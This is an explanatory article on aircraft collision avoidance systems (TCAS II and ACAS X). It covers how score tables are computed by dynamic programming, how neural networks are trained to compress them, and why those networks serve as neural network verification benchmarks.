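# Neural network verification benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance logic

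## Collision avoidance advisories, and what it means to verify a neural network

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells the pilot how to maneuver. Airliners today carry TCAS II. Its intended successor, the ACAS X family, chooses its advice using very large tables of precomputed scores. Researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce early or simplified versions of these tables in far less memory. These networks became standard test cases for neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about a network's outputs.

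### The last layer of protection

Aircraft are kept apart first by airspace design, which for instance gives eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes, and then by air traffic controllers, who instruct individual aircraft. A collision avoidance system matters when both have failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible impact, and it works independently of controllers and ground equipment. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) describes how two passenger aircraft came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta's airport in the summer of 2026 before their TCAS units intervened.

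The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey written partly by developers of ACAS X, distinguishes a traffic alert, which only points out a nearby aircraft, from a resolution advisory, which prescribes a maneuver, such as a descent of at least 1,500 ft per minute. The verification literature generally shortens "resolution advisory" to "advisory", and it counts "clear of conflict", the output that asks for no maneuver, as an advisory.

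Engineers measure safety by near mid-air collisions, or NMACs. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The definition does not depend on the shape of the aircraft, so a simulator can treat each one as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten ends in a collision.

TCAS II chooses an advisory by fixed rules. It projects each aircraft's current path in a straight line at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below certain thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation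 is 400 ft. "Do not climb" would give less than that, so TCAS II advises a descent at 1,500 ft per minute, which gives enough separation without the harsher descent at 2,500 ft per minute.

The rules generally work well. In simulation studies, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews complied. Problems arise when aircraft do something the rules' designers did not foresee. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev 154 followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their TCAS advisory was to climb. The crew of a Boeing 757 followed their advisory to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the version of TCAS II then in use could fail to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other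 in altitude. Version 7.1 later corrected this. Such corrections are slow because changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. Denser traffic has also caused more nuisance alerts, which reduce pilots' trust.

### ACAS X and its score tables

Since 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded work on a different approach, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table that scores each advisory for every state on a grid of encounter situations. Engineers compute the scores beforehand by dynamic programming, an optimization method that works backward from the moment of a possible collision. They set a large penalty for colliding and smaller ones for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and issues the best-scoring advisory.

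ACAS X needs the scores of all the advisories, not just the best-scoring advisory. Sensors give an uncertain picture of where the intruder is, so ACAS X averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the state. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each. It also adds penalties during the lookup, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. The score table is therefore the core of the advisory logic, and a neural network that reproduces the table replaces only that core.

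The state in every benchmark includes a time variable, τ (tau). ACAS X uses it because distance alone is a poor measure of danger. At the same range, a fast jet leaves much less time to react than a light aircraft. The meaning of τ depends on which maneuvers the table covers. For vertical advisories, τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and for horizontal advisories, it is the time until they lose vertical separation. In both cases, τ represents the dimension that the advisories cannot influence with a single number, which keeps the table from growing even larger.

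The family has several members, each for a different class of aircraft. RTCA and EUROCAE, which write avionics standards in the United States and Europe respectively, have published standards for most of them.

| Variant | Intended for | Advisories | Standard (RTCA / EUROCAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Crewed airliners, as successor to TCAS II | Vertical | DO-385 / ED-256 (2018), now DO-385A / ED-256A (2023) |
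| ACAS Xu | Uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | DO-386 / ED-275 (2020) |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | DO-396 (2022) / none |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Vertical and horizontal | In preparation in early 2026 |

An optional extension of ACAS Xa, called ACAS Xo, covers special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.

ACAS Xa is the furthest along. Since March 2025, a European Union (2025) regulation has allowed turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1. FlightGlobal called this the first major change in European collision avoidance rules since 2015. But a month after the rule took effect, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and it was uncertain when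 manufacturers would have equipment to sell. EUROCONTROL also listed ACAS Xu and sXu as not yet approved for European airspace.

In the United States, the FAA has issued a technical standard order for ACAS Xa, which specifies what a compliant unit must do. Congress then took up collision avoidance after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The February draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) would have the FAA set up a committee on requiring ACAS Xa on selected aircraft, but would not itself require the system. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, wants helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr once its standard exists, and its staff worried that the bill's detailed demands on cockpit alerts might harm the introduction of ACAS Xa. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators reached a deal on aviation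 safety reforms. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the deal's main requirement concerns ADS-B In, a receiver for the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and that the provisions on military aviation were still under negotiation.

### A table too large for the aircraft

The research on neural networks began with a storage problem, which was most severe for the horizontal advisories of ACAS Xu. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the raw output of the dynamic programming at hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180, to 600 million numbers that take up over 2 GB.

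Legacy avionics have no formal limit on table size, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. The two-gigabyte table was still nearly twenty times too large. Modern hardware could easily hold it, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted logic that would run on the old ones. Ordinary file compression does not help, because handling several intruders requires the whole table in memory, and a compressed file would have to be unpacked to its full size before use.

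Storing the table is still a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, compares the 2 GB table with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. It presents this shortfall as an obstacle to ACAS X in general. That seems too broad, because Julian and colleagues reported that a simpler method that exploits repeated scores was adequate for an earlier version of ACAS Xa, whose tables cover only vertical advisories.

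To reduce the storage ACAS Xu needs, they trained a neural network to approximate the table and stored only the network's parameters, which take up about a thousandth of the space.

The networks in the verification literature are research prototypes, not systems that choose advisories on airliners. The best known are the ACAS Xu networks, a set of 45 trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. Two other sets come from VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, open-source models that Julian and Kochenderfer built because parts of ACAS X were unfinished and not public. Their 2019 paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes the two models as "notional examples" inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full state spaces of the real systems are up to four orders of magnitude larger.

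The ACAS X systems that regulators have approved or standardized appear to use lookup tables. EUROCONTROL describes an ACAS X computer that uses a numeric lookup table in real time. The scope of an ACAS X algorithm description, reproduced in the standards catalog GlobalSpec, also refers to "lookup tables". Manufacturers perform lookups in a supplied table and install a new one when the logic changes, according to Katz and colleagues, who mention neural networks only as a form of compression explored in recent work. None of these accounts suggests that any fielded ACAS X uses a network in place of its table.

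### The verification question

A network of the kind used here is a chain of simple calculations. It is "feed-forward", meaning that numbers pass through it in one direction, from the input through a series of hidden layers to the output. If xᵢ is the list of numbers in one layer, the next layer is

xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is a table of weights, bᵢ is a list of offsets, and training sets both. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer omits the ReLU. In the network that Julian and colleagues trained, the input consists of seven numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, τ and the previous advisory. The output consists of five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right".

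Every step in the network is either linear or replaces negative values with zero, so the network is piecewise linear, and its graph consists of flat pieces that join at creases. Unlike the table, the network also gives an answer at every point between the grid points, and nobody can tell what that answer will be just by reading the weights.

Verification asks whether a property holds. A property names a region of inputs X and a condition on the output, and it holds if

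for every x in X, the output f(x) meets the condition.

If any input in X produces an output that breaks the condition, the property is violated and that input is a counterexample. A typical property, given by Katz and colleagues, is that the network should always recommend an upward advisory when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below the ownship.

Testing can refute a property like this, but it cannot prove one. Suppose an engineer tests a network with five continuous inputs on an even grid of about a million points. That sounds thorough, yet it allows only sixteen values per input, since 16⁵ is 1,048,576. If the distance to the intruder runs from 0 to 50,000 ft, neighboring test points lie some 3,300 ft apart, more than six times the horizontal NMAC distance. Now let the network contain three ReLU units that together add this term to the score for "clear of conflict":

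ReLU(d − 4,000) − 2·ReLU(d − 5,000) + ReLU(d − 6,000),

where d is the distance in feet. The term is zero up to 4,000 ft, climbs to 1,000 at 5,000 ft, falls back to zero at 6,000 ft and stays there. The grid has points at about 3,333 and 6,667 ft and none between, so the term is zero at every point tested. An intruder at 5,000 ft could nevertheless get "clear of conflict" when the ownship ought to turn.

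Random test points would soon expose this fault, because it affects a twenty-fifth of all distances. But a deeper network can have a fault confined to a narrow range of each of its five inputs. If that range is a twenty-fifth of each input's full range, the fault fills roughly one ten-millionth of the input space, and a million random points will miss it about nine times in ten. Testing more points improves the odds of finding such a fault but can't prove that there is none. Simulating whole encounters has the same limitation, and Katz and colleagues note that if an NMAC has a probability of one in a billion, even estimating that probability takes billions of simulated encounters.

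A verification tool uses the network's weights to analyze all the inputs in the region X together, and either proves that no counterexample exists, finds one, or runs out of time. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those in X, and it shows only that the network meets the specified condition.

That last restriction matters a good deal for aircraft. One early property of the ACAS Xu networks was that an intruder approaching from the left should produce a strong right turn. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. They are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single output of the network. But an encounter is closed-loop, since every advisory changes the ownship's path and the new positions become the input for the next advisory, a second or so later. A network can pass every open-loop check and still issue a series of reasonable-looking advisories that steer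 two aircraft into an NMAC.

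## How the simplified models compute their score tables

The networks approximate tables of scores. Each score estimates the total penalty, over the rest of the encounter, for issuing one advisory now and the best available advisory in every later second. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS compute these scores by the same method as ACAS X, but with fewer variables and narrower ranges.

### States, advisories, transitions and costs

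The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with partly random outcomes. A state s describes the encounter at one moment, using variables such as the intruder's relative altitude and both aircraft's vertical rates. An action a is an advisory. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the encounter moves from state s to state s′ in one second if the system issues advisory a. The reward R(s, a) expresses the designers' penalties for NMACs, alerts and changes of advice as negative numbers.

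"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and advisory, not on how the encounter reached that state. Anything from the past that matters must therefore be part of the state, so every model in the family includes the previous advisory. The models penalize switching from "climb" to "descend" more than advising a descent for the first time, which they can do only if the state records the previous advisory.

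Julian and Kochenderfer write Q(s, a) for the score of advisory a in state s. All scores start at zero, and a program then updates them with the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over all advisories a′ available in each of them. The new score is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best scores available one second later, weighted by the probability of each next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so repeated updates converge to fixed values.

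The time variable τ falls by one every second until it reaches zero, so a state with τ = 10 can lead only to states with τ = 9. Once the scores for τ = 9 are final, a single pass produces those for τ = 10. The calculation can therefore start at τ = 0 and work backward in time. At τ = 0, the aircraft have lost separation in the other dimension, so the current state is enough to determine whether there is an NMAC. Only this layer needs repeated passes, because its states lead to other states with τ = 0.

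### One update by hand

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) give the costs used in this example in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report on a forerunner of ACAS X. They assigned a cost of 1 to an NMAC, 0.01 to an alert, 0.01 to reversing an advisory and 0.009 to strengthening one. They also gave a reward of 0.0001 for every second without an advisory. The lowest total cost is best, and reversing the signs turns the costs into scores.

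Suppose that one step lasts four seconds and that the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h, is always a multiple of 100 ft. Without an advisory, h stays the same with probability 0.5, and rises or falls by 100 ft with probability 0.25 each. An ownship descending at 1,500 ft per minute loses 100 ft in four seconds, so after "descend", h rises by 100 ft with probability 0.5, and stays the same or rises by 200 ft with probability 0.25 each. After "climb", h falls by the same amounts with the same probabilities. An NMAC occurs if h is 0 when τ reaches 0. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores the other small penalties and the discount.

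For example, an intruder might be 100 ft above the ownship (h = 100 ft) four seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Without an advisory, h has a one-in-four chance of falling to 0, so the expected cost is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A climb leads to h = 0 half the time, so its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51. A descent can't lead to h = 0, so its expected cost is 0.01. "Descend" is therefore the best advisory, and 0.01 becomes the cost of this state. The same calculation gives lowest expected costs of 0.26 at h = 0 and 0 at h = 200 ft.

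The next step back is τ = 8, four seconds earlier, with the intruder 200 ft above. Without an advisory, h falls to 100 ft with probability 0.25, and that state has a cost of 0.01. Otherwise h stays at 200 ft or rises to 300 ft, and both of those states have a cost of 0. The expected cost of waiting is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. A descent has an immediate cost of 0.01, so the system waits.

| Intruder above ownship by | τ | No advisory | Descend | Climb |
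|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 4 s | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 ft | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 200 ft | 4 s | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0 ft | 8 s | 0.135 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 ft | 8 s | 0.07 | 0.0125 | 0.145 |
| 200 ft | 8 s | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The system waits at 200 ft because an advisory issued four seconds later would still resolve the encounter, and three times out of four no advisory will be needed. This behavior doesn't come from a hand-written rule. At h = 0 the two maneuvers score equally, so the designers have to decide in advance which one to prefer.

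### What the full calculation adds

The 2011 model had five state variables and 8.7 million grid points, and a single processor core filled its table in less than a minute. Following every possible path through an encounter would be infeasible. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) puts the number of paths above the number of particles in the universe. The recursion avoids following each path because it stores only the best value for each state, however many paths lead to that state.

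Some of the resulting behavior surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and a possible collision is still some way off, the optimized logic delays its alert. Waiting makes it clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below, so the logic can avoid issuing an advisory that it would later have to reverse. In the simplified 2011 model, the logic also issued no alerts in the last five seconds, because the model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond and an alert that late would add a penalty without having any effect.

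A table depends closely on the assumptions behind it. For example, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an early ACAS X table issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in a set of simulated approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to optimize it did not include such approaches. The costs are also a matter of judgment. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they had chosen theirs "somewhat arbitrarily", and they recomputed the table with different alert costs to see how safety and the alert rate changed.

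With the costs above, their table allowed 3 NMACs in a million simulated head-on encounters, compared with 169 for TCAS, and it alerted about 30% less often. But the test favored the table, because the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model that had produced it. The two researchers presented the simulation as a stress test, not as an estimate of performance in real airspace.

The scores of competing advisories can be very close. In one example encounter, the chosen advisory was to descend, with an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for issuing no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. An error of just over 0.001 could have changed the choice, which makes it difficult to train a network to approximate such scores.

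### VerticalCAS

In VerticalCAS, the open model of ACAS Xa, the state consists of the intruder's relative altitude h, the vertical rates of the ownship and the intruder, τ (here the time to loss of horizontal separation), and the previous advisory. The system chooses one of nine advisories every second, and each restricts how the ownship may accelerate.

| Advisory | Meaning | Vertical rate required | Ownship acceleration, ft/s² |
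|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | Any | −10.7 to 10.7 |
| DNC | Do not climb | Zero or downward | −16.1 to −8.33 |
| DND | Do not descend | Zero or upward | 8.33 to 16.1 |
| DES1500 | Descend | At least 1,500 ft/min down | −16.2 to −8.33 |
| CL1500 | Climb | At least 1,500 ft/min up | 8.33 to 16.2 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent | At least 1,500 ft/min down | −16.2 to −10.7 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb | At least 1,500 ft/min up | 10.7 to 16.2 |
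| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent | At least 2,500 ft/min down | −16.2 to −10.7 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb | At least 2,500 ft/min up | 10.7 to 16.2 |

The pilot accelerates within the given range until the aircraft reaches the required vertical rate, then holds that rate. An aircraft that already complies keeps its current rate.

DES1500 and SDES1500 require the same rate of descent and differ only in the pilot's assumed acceleration. The distinction comes from the 2011 model, in which the pilot was assumed to accelerate at a quarter of g in response to a first advisory and a third of g in response to any later one. In that model, SDES1500 could only follow another advisory. It either reversed a climb advisory or weakened an advisory to descend at 2,500 ft per minute. "Do not climb" and "do not descend" were added after the 2011 model, which left out such preventive advisories.

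If ḣ stands for a vertical rate and ḧ for an acceleration, one second of flight changes the relative altitude to

h + ḣ_int + ½ḧ_int − ḣ_own − ½ḧ_own.

Each aircraft's vertical rate changes by its acceleration, and τ falls by one. The intruder may accelerate by up to an eighth of g in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer reduce each aircraft's range of accelerations to three values, so each combination of state and advisory has nine possible outcomes. The middle value has probability 0.5, and each extreme has probability 0.25.

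For example, a level ownship that receives DES1500 most probably accelerates downward at about 12.3 ft/s². After one second it is about 6 ft lower, and after about two seconds it reaches the required rate. But near h = 0 the altitude grid has points only every 25 ft, so a state 6 ft from a grid point has no entry of its own. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos handled such states by dividing their probability among the surrounding grid points, giving more to the nearer ones. Here, about three quarters would go to the point for unchanged altitude and one quarter to its neighbor. Rounding to the nearest point would record no change in altitude. The VerticalCAS table generator requires a grid-interpolation package, so it presumably does something similar.

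The rewards penalize NMACs, unnecessary alerts, and advisories that reverse, strengthen or weaken the previous one. They also penalize "crossing" advisories, which send the ownship through the intruder's altitude.

The grid is fine where small differences matter and coarse elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues list the grid as released. Altitude points lie 25 ft apart within 100 ft of the ownship and 1,000 ft apart beyond 4,000 ft, out to 8,000 ft above and below. That makes 65 altitudes. Each vertical rate has 39 values, and τ has 41, one for every second from 0 to 40. For each previous advisory, the table therefore has

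65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points.

Each of the nine previous advisories has its own table, for a total of about 36.5 million states. Each state needs nine scores, or about 328 million numbers in all. At four bytes each, these take up the 1.22 GB that Julian and Kochenderfer report. The computation took a few minutes and used Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a form of the recursion in which each update can use new scores from the same pass.

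### HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS models ACAS Xu's turn advisories. Three variables describe the horizontal geometry of the two aircraft: the range ρ to the intruder, the intruder's bearing θ from the ownship's nose, and the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's. The state also includes the aircraft's constant speeds, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until vertical separation is lost.

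There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" lets the ownship turn at up to 1.5° per second in either direction. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1° to 2° per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 2° to 4° per second. The intruder may turn at up to 1° per second. As in VerticalCAS, the middle of each range has probability 0.5 and each extreme has probability 0.25.

The motion is harder to compute than in the vertical model because the state describes everything relative to an ownship that is itself turning. Place the ownship at the origin, flying along the x-axis at speed v and turning at a constant rate u in radians per second. One second later it is at

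x = v · sin(u) / u, y = v · (1 − cos(u)) / u.

The program moves the intruder the same way, starting from the intruder's position and heading. It then calculates the new range and bearing from the two positions, and subtracts the ownship's turn from both the bearing and the relative heading.

Under these formulas, turn advisories have to come early. At 200 ft/s, a strong left turn of 3° per second moves the ownship only about 5 ft sideways in the first second. After ten seconds, the ownship is about 510 ft from its original line, just over the 500 ft that defines an NMAC. In that time, two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at that speed, would have closed nearly 4,000 ft.

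The penalties resemble those in VerticalCAS, with one added to discourage the system from announcing "clear of conflict" after a turn advisory while the aircraft are still on a collision course.

Two versions of the model are in circulation. The 2019 paper sets the ownship's speed to 200 ft/s and the intruder's to 185 ft/s, with ranges up to 50,000 ft. The released code, as Christensen and colleagues describe it, uses 200 ft/s for both and extends the range to 56,000 ft. Its grid has 32 ranges, including one at 510 ft, just outside the NMAC radius. Bearing and relative heading have 41 values each, at intervals of 9° from −180° to 180°. For each combination of τ and previous advisory, the table has

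32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points.

HorizontalCAS has 40 of these tables, one for each combination of eight τ values (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds) and five previous advisories. The recursion counts τ down in single seconds, so the calculation in the 2019 paper covered every second from 0 to 80, or 21.8 million states, but the networks were trained only on the eight selected values. In use, the system rounds τ down to the nearest stored value. With 59 seconds left, it uses the scores for 40 seconds, as if the aircraft would lose vertical separation sooner than they will.

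The angular grid is coarse at long range. At 11,000 ft, neighboring bearings are about 1,700 ft apart, more than three times the NMAC radius.

### How the tables compare with ACAS Xu

The 45 published networks come from the early ACAS Xu table, which uses the same seven variables as HorizontalCAS but lets both speeds vary. Even after the developers reduced the number of states, the table had 120 million, each with five scores.

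| Table | States | Scores per state | Scores in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS, as released | 2.2 million | 5 | 10.8 million |
| VerticalCAS, as released | 36.5 million | 9 | 328 million |
| Early ACAS Xu, after thinning | 120 million | 5 | 600 million |

The two open models are simplified to very different degrees. VerticalCAS has more than half as many scores as the ACAS Xu table, while HorizontalCAS has less than a fiftieth as many.

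The ACAS Xu table contains a good deal of repetition. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) reports that mirroring an encounter from left to right gives similar scores, with left and right turns exchanged. The turn rates in HorizontalCAS are also symmetric, so its table should have the same property. A network trained on either table learns the symmetry only approximately unless its designers build it in.

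### What the repositories contain

The code for both models is on GitHub. *VerticalCAS*, published by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) in 2018, has three parts. The first, written in Julia, solves the decision process on several processors at once and writes the table to a file. The second, in Python, splits the table by previous advisory and trains a network on each part. The third draws interactive maps showing which advisory the table or a network would issue at each position.

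The repository is less than 1 MB, so it can't include the 1.22 GB table, and users have to generate the table themselves. The license allows them to change the code, so a researcher can alter a penalty, recompute the scores within minutes, train new networks on the result and check them against the exact table. However, the software is aging. SISL tested the training code with Python 2.7 and the viewer with Julia 0.6, and the last update was in September 2020.

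*pyCASX*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), connects networks for both simplified models to the flight simulator FlightGear. Its developers describe it as an implementation of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, although it runs the simplified models. They warn that advisories are not valid when users convert the networks to ONNX or PyTorch format.

### How far the models are from the standards

Christensen and colleagues compared the released models with DO-385 and DO-386, the RTCA standards for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

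| Feature | Simplified model | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speeds, horizontal model | 200 ft/s (about 120 knots) for both | 0 to 600 knots |
| Range to intruder | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Horizontal advice | Two turn rates in each direction | Turns toward a target track, combined with vertical advice |
| Vertical rates | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |
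| Vertical advisories | 9 | About 14 |
| Previous advisory | One index | Direction, strength, crossing and coordination, among other details |

The fixed speed is probably the most serious restriction in HorizontalCAS. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 200 ft/s, take 140 seconds to cover the model's full range. At 1,200 knots, the highest closing speed in the standard, they would take about 28 seconds. Results for HorizontalCAS therefore don't apply to encounters between fast jets.

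Replacing the previous advisory with a single index also discards timing information. The 2011 model used 23 values for this variable because it counted down the seconds until the pilot would respond. VerticalCAS has only nine, so its table can't distinguish a pilot who has just heard "descend" from one who heard it four seconds ago and is about to act.

Neither model includes coordination between aircraft. When two TCAS units detect each other, each sends the other a message such as "do not climb". If both simultaneously choose incompatible maneuvers, the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse its maneuver. Kochenderfer and colleagues planned to keep this mechanism in the airliner version of ACAS X. The intruder in VerticalCAS drifts at random and accelerates at no more than an eighth of g, whereas TCAS's calculations use a quarter of g for a pilot obeying a first advisory.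 An intruder that follows its own collision avoidance system can therefore move in ways that the VerticalCAS table does not account for.

Christensen and colleagues also estimated how large the tables would be if they covered the full ranges in the standards at a similar grid spacing. Their estimate for ACAS Xu was about 1.2 billion states for each combination of τ and previous advisory, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. Their estimate for ACAS Xa was about 130 million states for each previous advisory, compared with 4,053,465 in VerticalCAS.

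The ACAS Xu estimate of 1.2 billion states per partition is ten times the size of the entire thinned table that Julian and colleagues compressed. Before thinning, that table was 180 times larger, with roughly 22 billion states. Forty partitions of the estimated size would hold 48 billion. The estimate is therefore of the same order as the raw output of the dynamic programming, and an operational table could be far smaller.

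## Training networks to reproduce a score table

A score table already contains the right answer for every state on its grid, so a network trained on it only has to reproduce known numbers in less space. Most networks, such as those that classify photographs, have the harder task of handling inputs they have never seen, so engineers hold back part of the data for testing. Christensen and colleagues instead use the whole table for training, validation and testing. They note that earlier work on these tables even encouraged overfitting, which is normally a fault.

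This lets a program compute the exact error rate on the grid and list every state where the network changes the best advisory. But aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. Between points, the table returns the scores of the nearest point, while the network computes its own, and training never compares the two. Christensen and colleagues write that their training covers "every possible scenario", but it covers only the grid points.

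### A loss that protects the best advisory

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The usual loss for numerical targets is the squared error, which produces accurate scores but does nothing to keep two close scores in the right order.

Suppose a table gives the five scores below, where the highest is best, and two networks each get two of them wrong by 0.03.

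| Advisory | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | −1.00 | −1.03 | −0.97 |
| Clear of conflict | −1.04 | −1.01 | −1.07 |
| Weak right | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Strong left | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Strong right | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

Network A issues "clear of conflict" when the ownship should turn left, while Network B gives the correct advisory. Both have the same squared error, 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018, so training on squared error does not favor B.

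Julian and colleagues replaced the squared error with an asymmetric loss, which penalizes an error more heavily if it could change the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer give a formula for the version they used with VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. If e is the network's score minus the table's score, the loss for each advisory is

c · (N − 1) · (e² + |e|) if the network underestimates the best advisory,

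c · (e² + |e|) if the network overestimates any other advisory,

e² in all other cases.

N is the number of advisories, and c is a constant set to 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having only one best advisory and N − 1 others.

Network A underestimates "weak left", which adds 40 × 4 × (0.0009 + 0.03) = 4.94 to its loss. It also overestimates "clear of conflict", which adds 40 × (0.0009 + 0.03) = 1.24. Its total loss is 6.18. Both of network B's errors are in the harmless direction, so its loss is still 0.0018, less than 1/3,000 of network A's.

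Julian and Kochenderfer added the |e| term to strengthen the correction of small errors. The slope of e² approaches zero as the error shrinks, so squared error alone would hardly correct an error of 0.03.

In states where the ACAS Xu table advises a turn, a network trained on plain squared error gave the same advisory 72–74% of the time, depending on the turn. A network trained with the asymmetric loss did so 90–94% of the time.

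The loss does little to preserve the order of the advisories below the best one. Julian and colleagues reported in 2016 that the network changed the best advisory in 2.07% of states, but changed the order of the best two in 23.83%. This order matters when ACAS X combines scores for several intruders, because an advisory that ranks second for each intruder can score best overall. In one simulation, ten aircraft that all used the networks stayed at least 5,564 ft apart, but a single simulation is weak evidence of how often the altered order causes trouble.

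A network could instead learn only which advisory is best. Julian and colleagues rejected this option because the system needs the scores themselves. Christensen and colleagues later found that it worked well on the grid.

### Decision trees and one large network

Julian and colleagues tried simpler methods before turning to neural networks. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it did barely better than predicting the average score everywhere.

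A decision tree did better. At each branch, it compares one input with a threshold, such as whether the intruder is closer than a certain distance. Each path ends at a leaf, which stores the average scores of the table states that reach it. Deeper trees are more accurate but use more memory.

The 2016 paper also tested "origami compression", which splits the table into 25 smaller ones and stores similar or mirror-image tables only once. A tolerance sets how similar two tables must be before they share storage.

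| Method | Size | States where the best advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, lowest tolerance | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Origami, highest tolerance | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | Over 6% |
| One large neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.02% |

Only the neural network was both accurate and well below the 120 MB target for legacy avionics. Some of the largest decision trees were more accurate, but they exceeded 100 MB.

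The network had six hidden layers that narrowed toward the output, and 600,000 parameters of four bytes each. Julian and colleagues tried different numbers of hidden layers and found little improvement beyond six. Training took four days on four graphics processors, with 1,200 passes through the table.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network. The network also issued slightly fewer alerts and reversals.

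More recent work weakens the storage argument for neural networks. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed a set of ACAS Xu tables without changing any advisory. A binary decision diagram tests the state one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. Their five diagrams, one for each previous advisory, take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total. But the diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores needed to handle several intruders together. For an aircraft facing only one intruder at a time, they would be a better choice than neural networks because they make no errors on the grid.

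### Making the network fast enough

The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, averaging 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer. The system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. If each intruder has ten state estimates, for example, that makes 300 evaluations, or 0.18 seconds. Looking ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last requires more evaluations, and legacy avionics are much slower than a modern computer.

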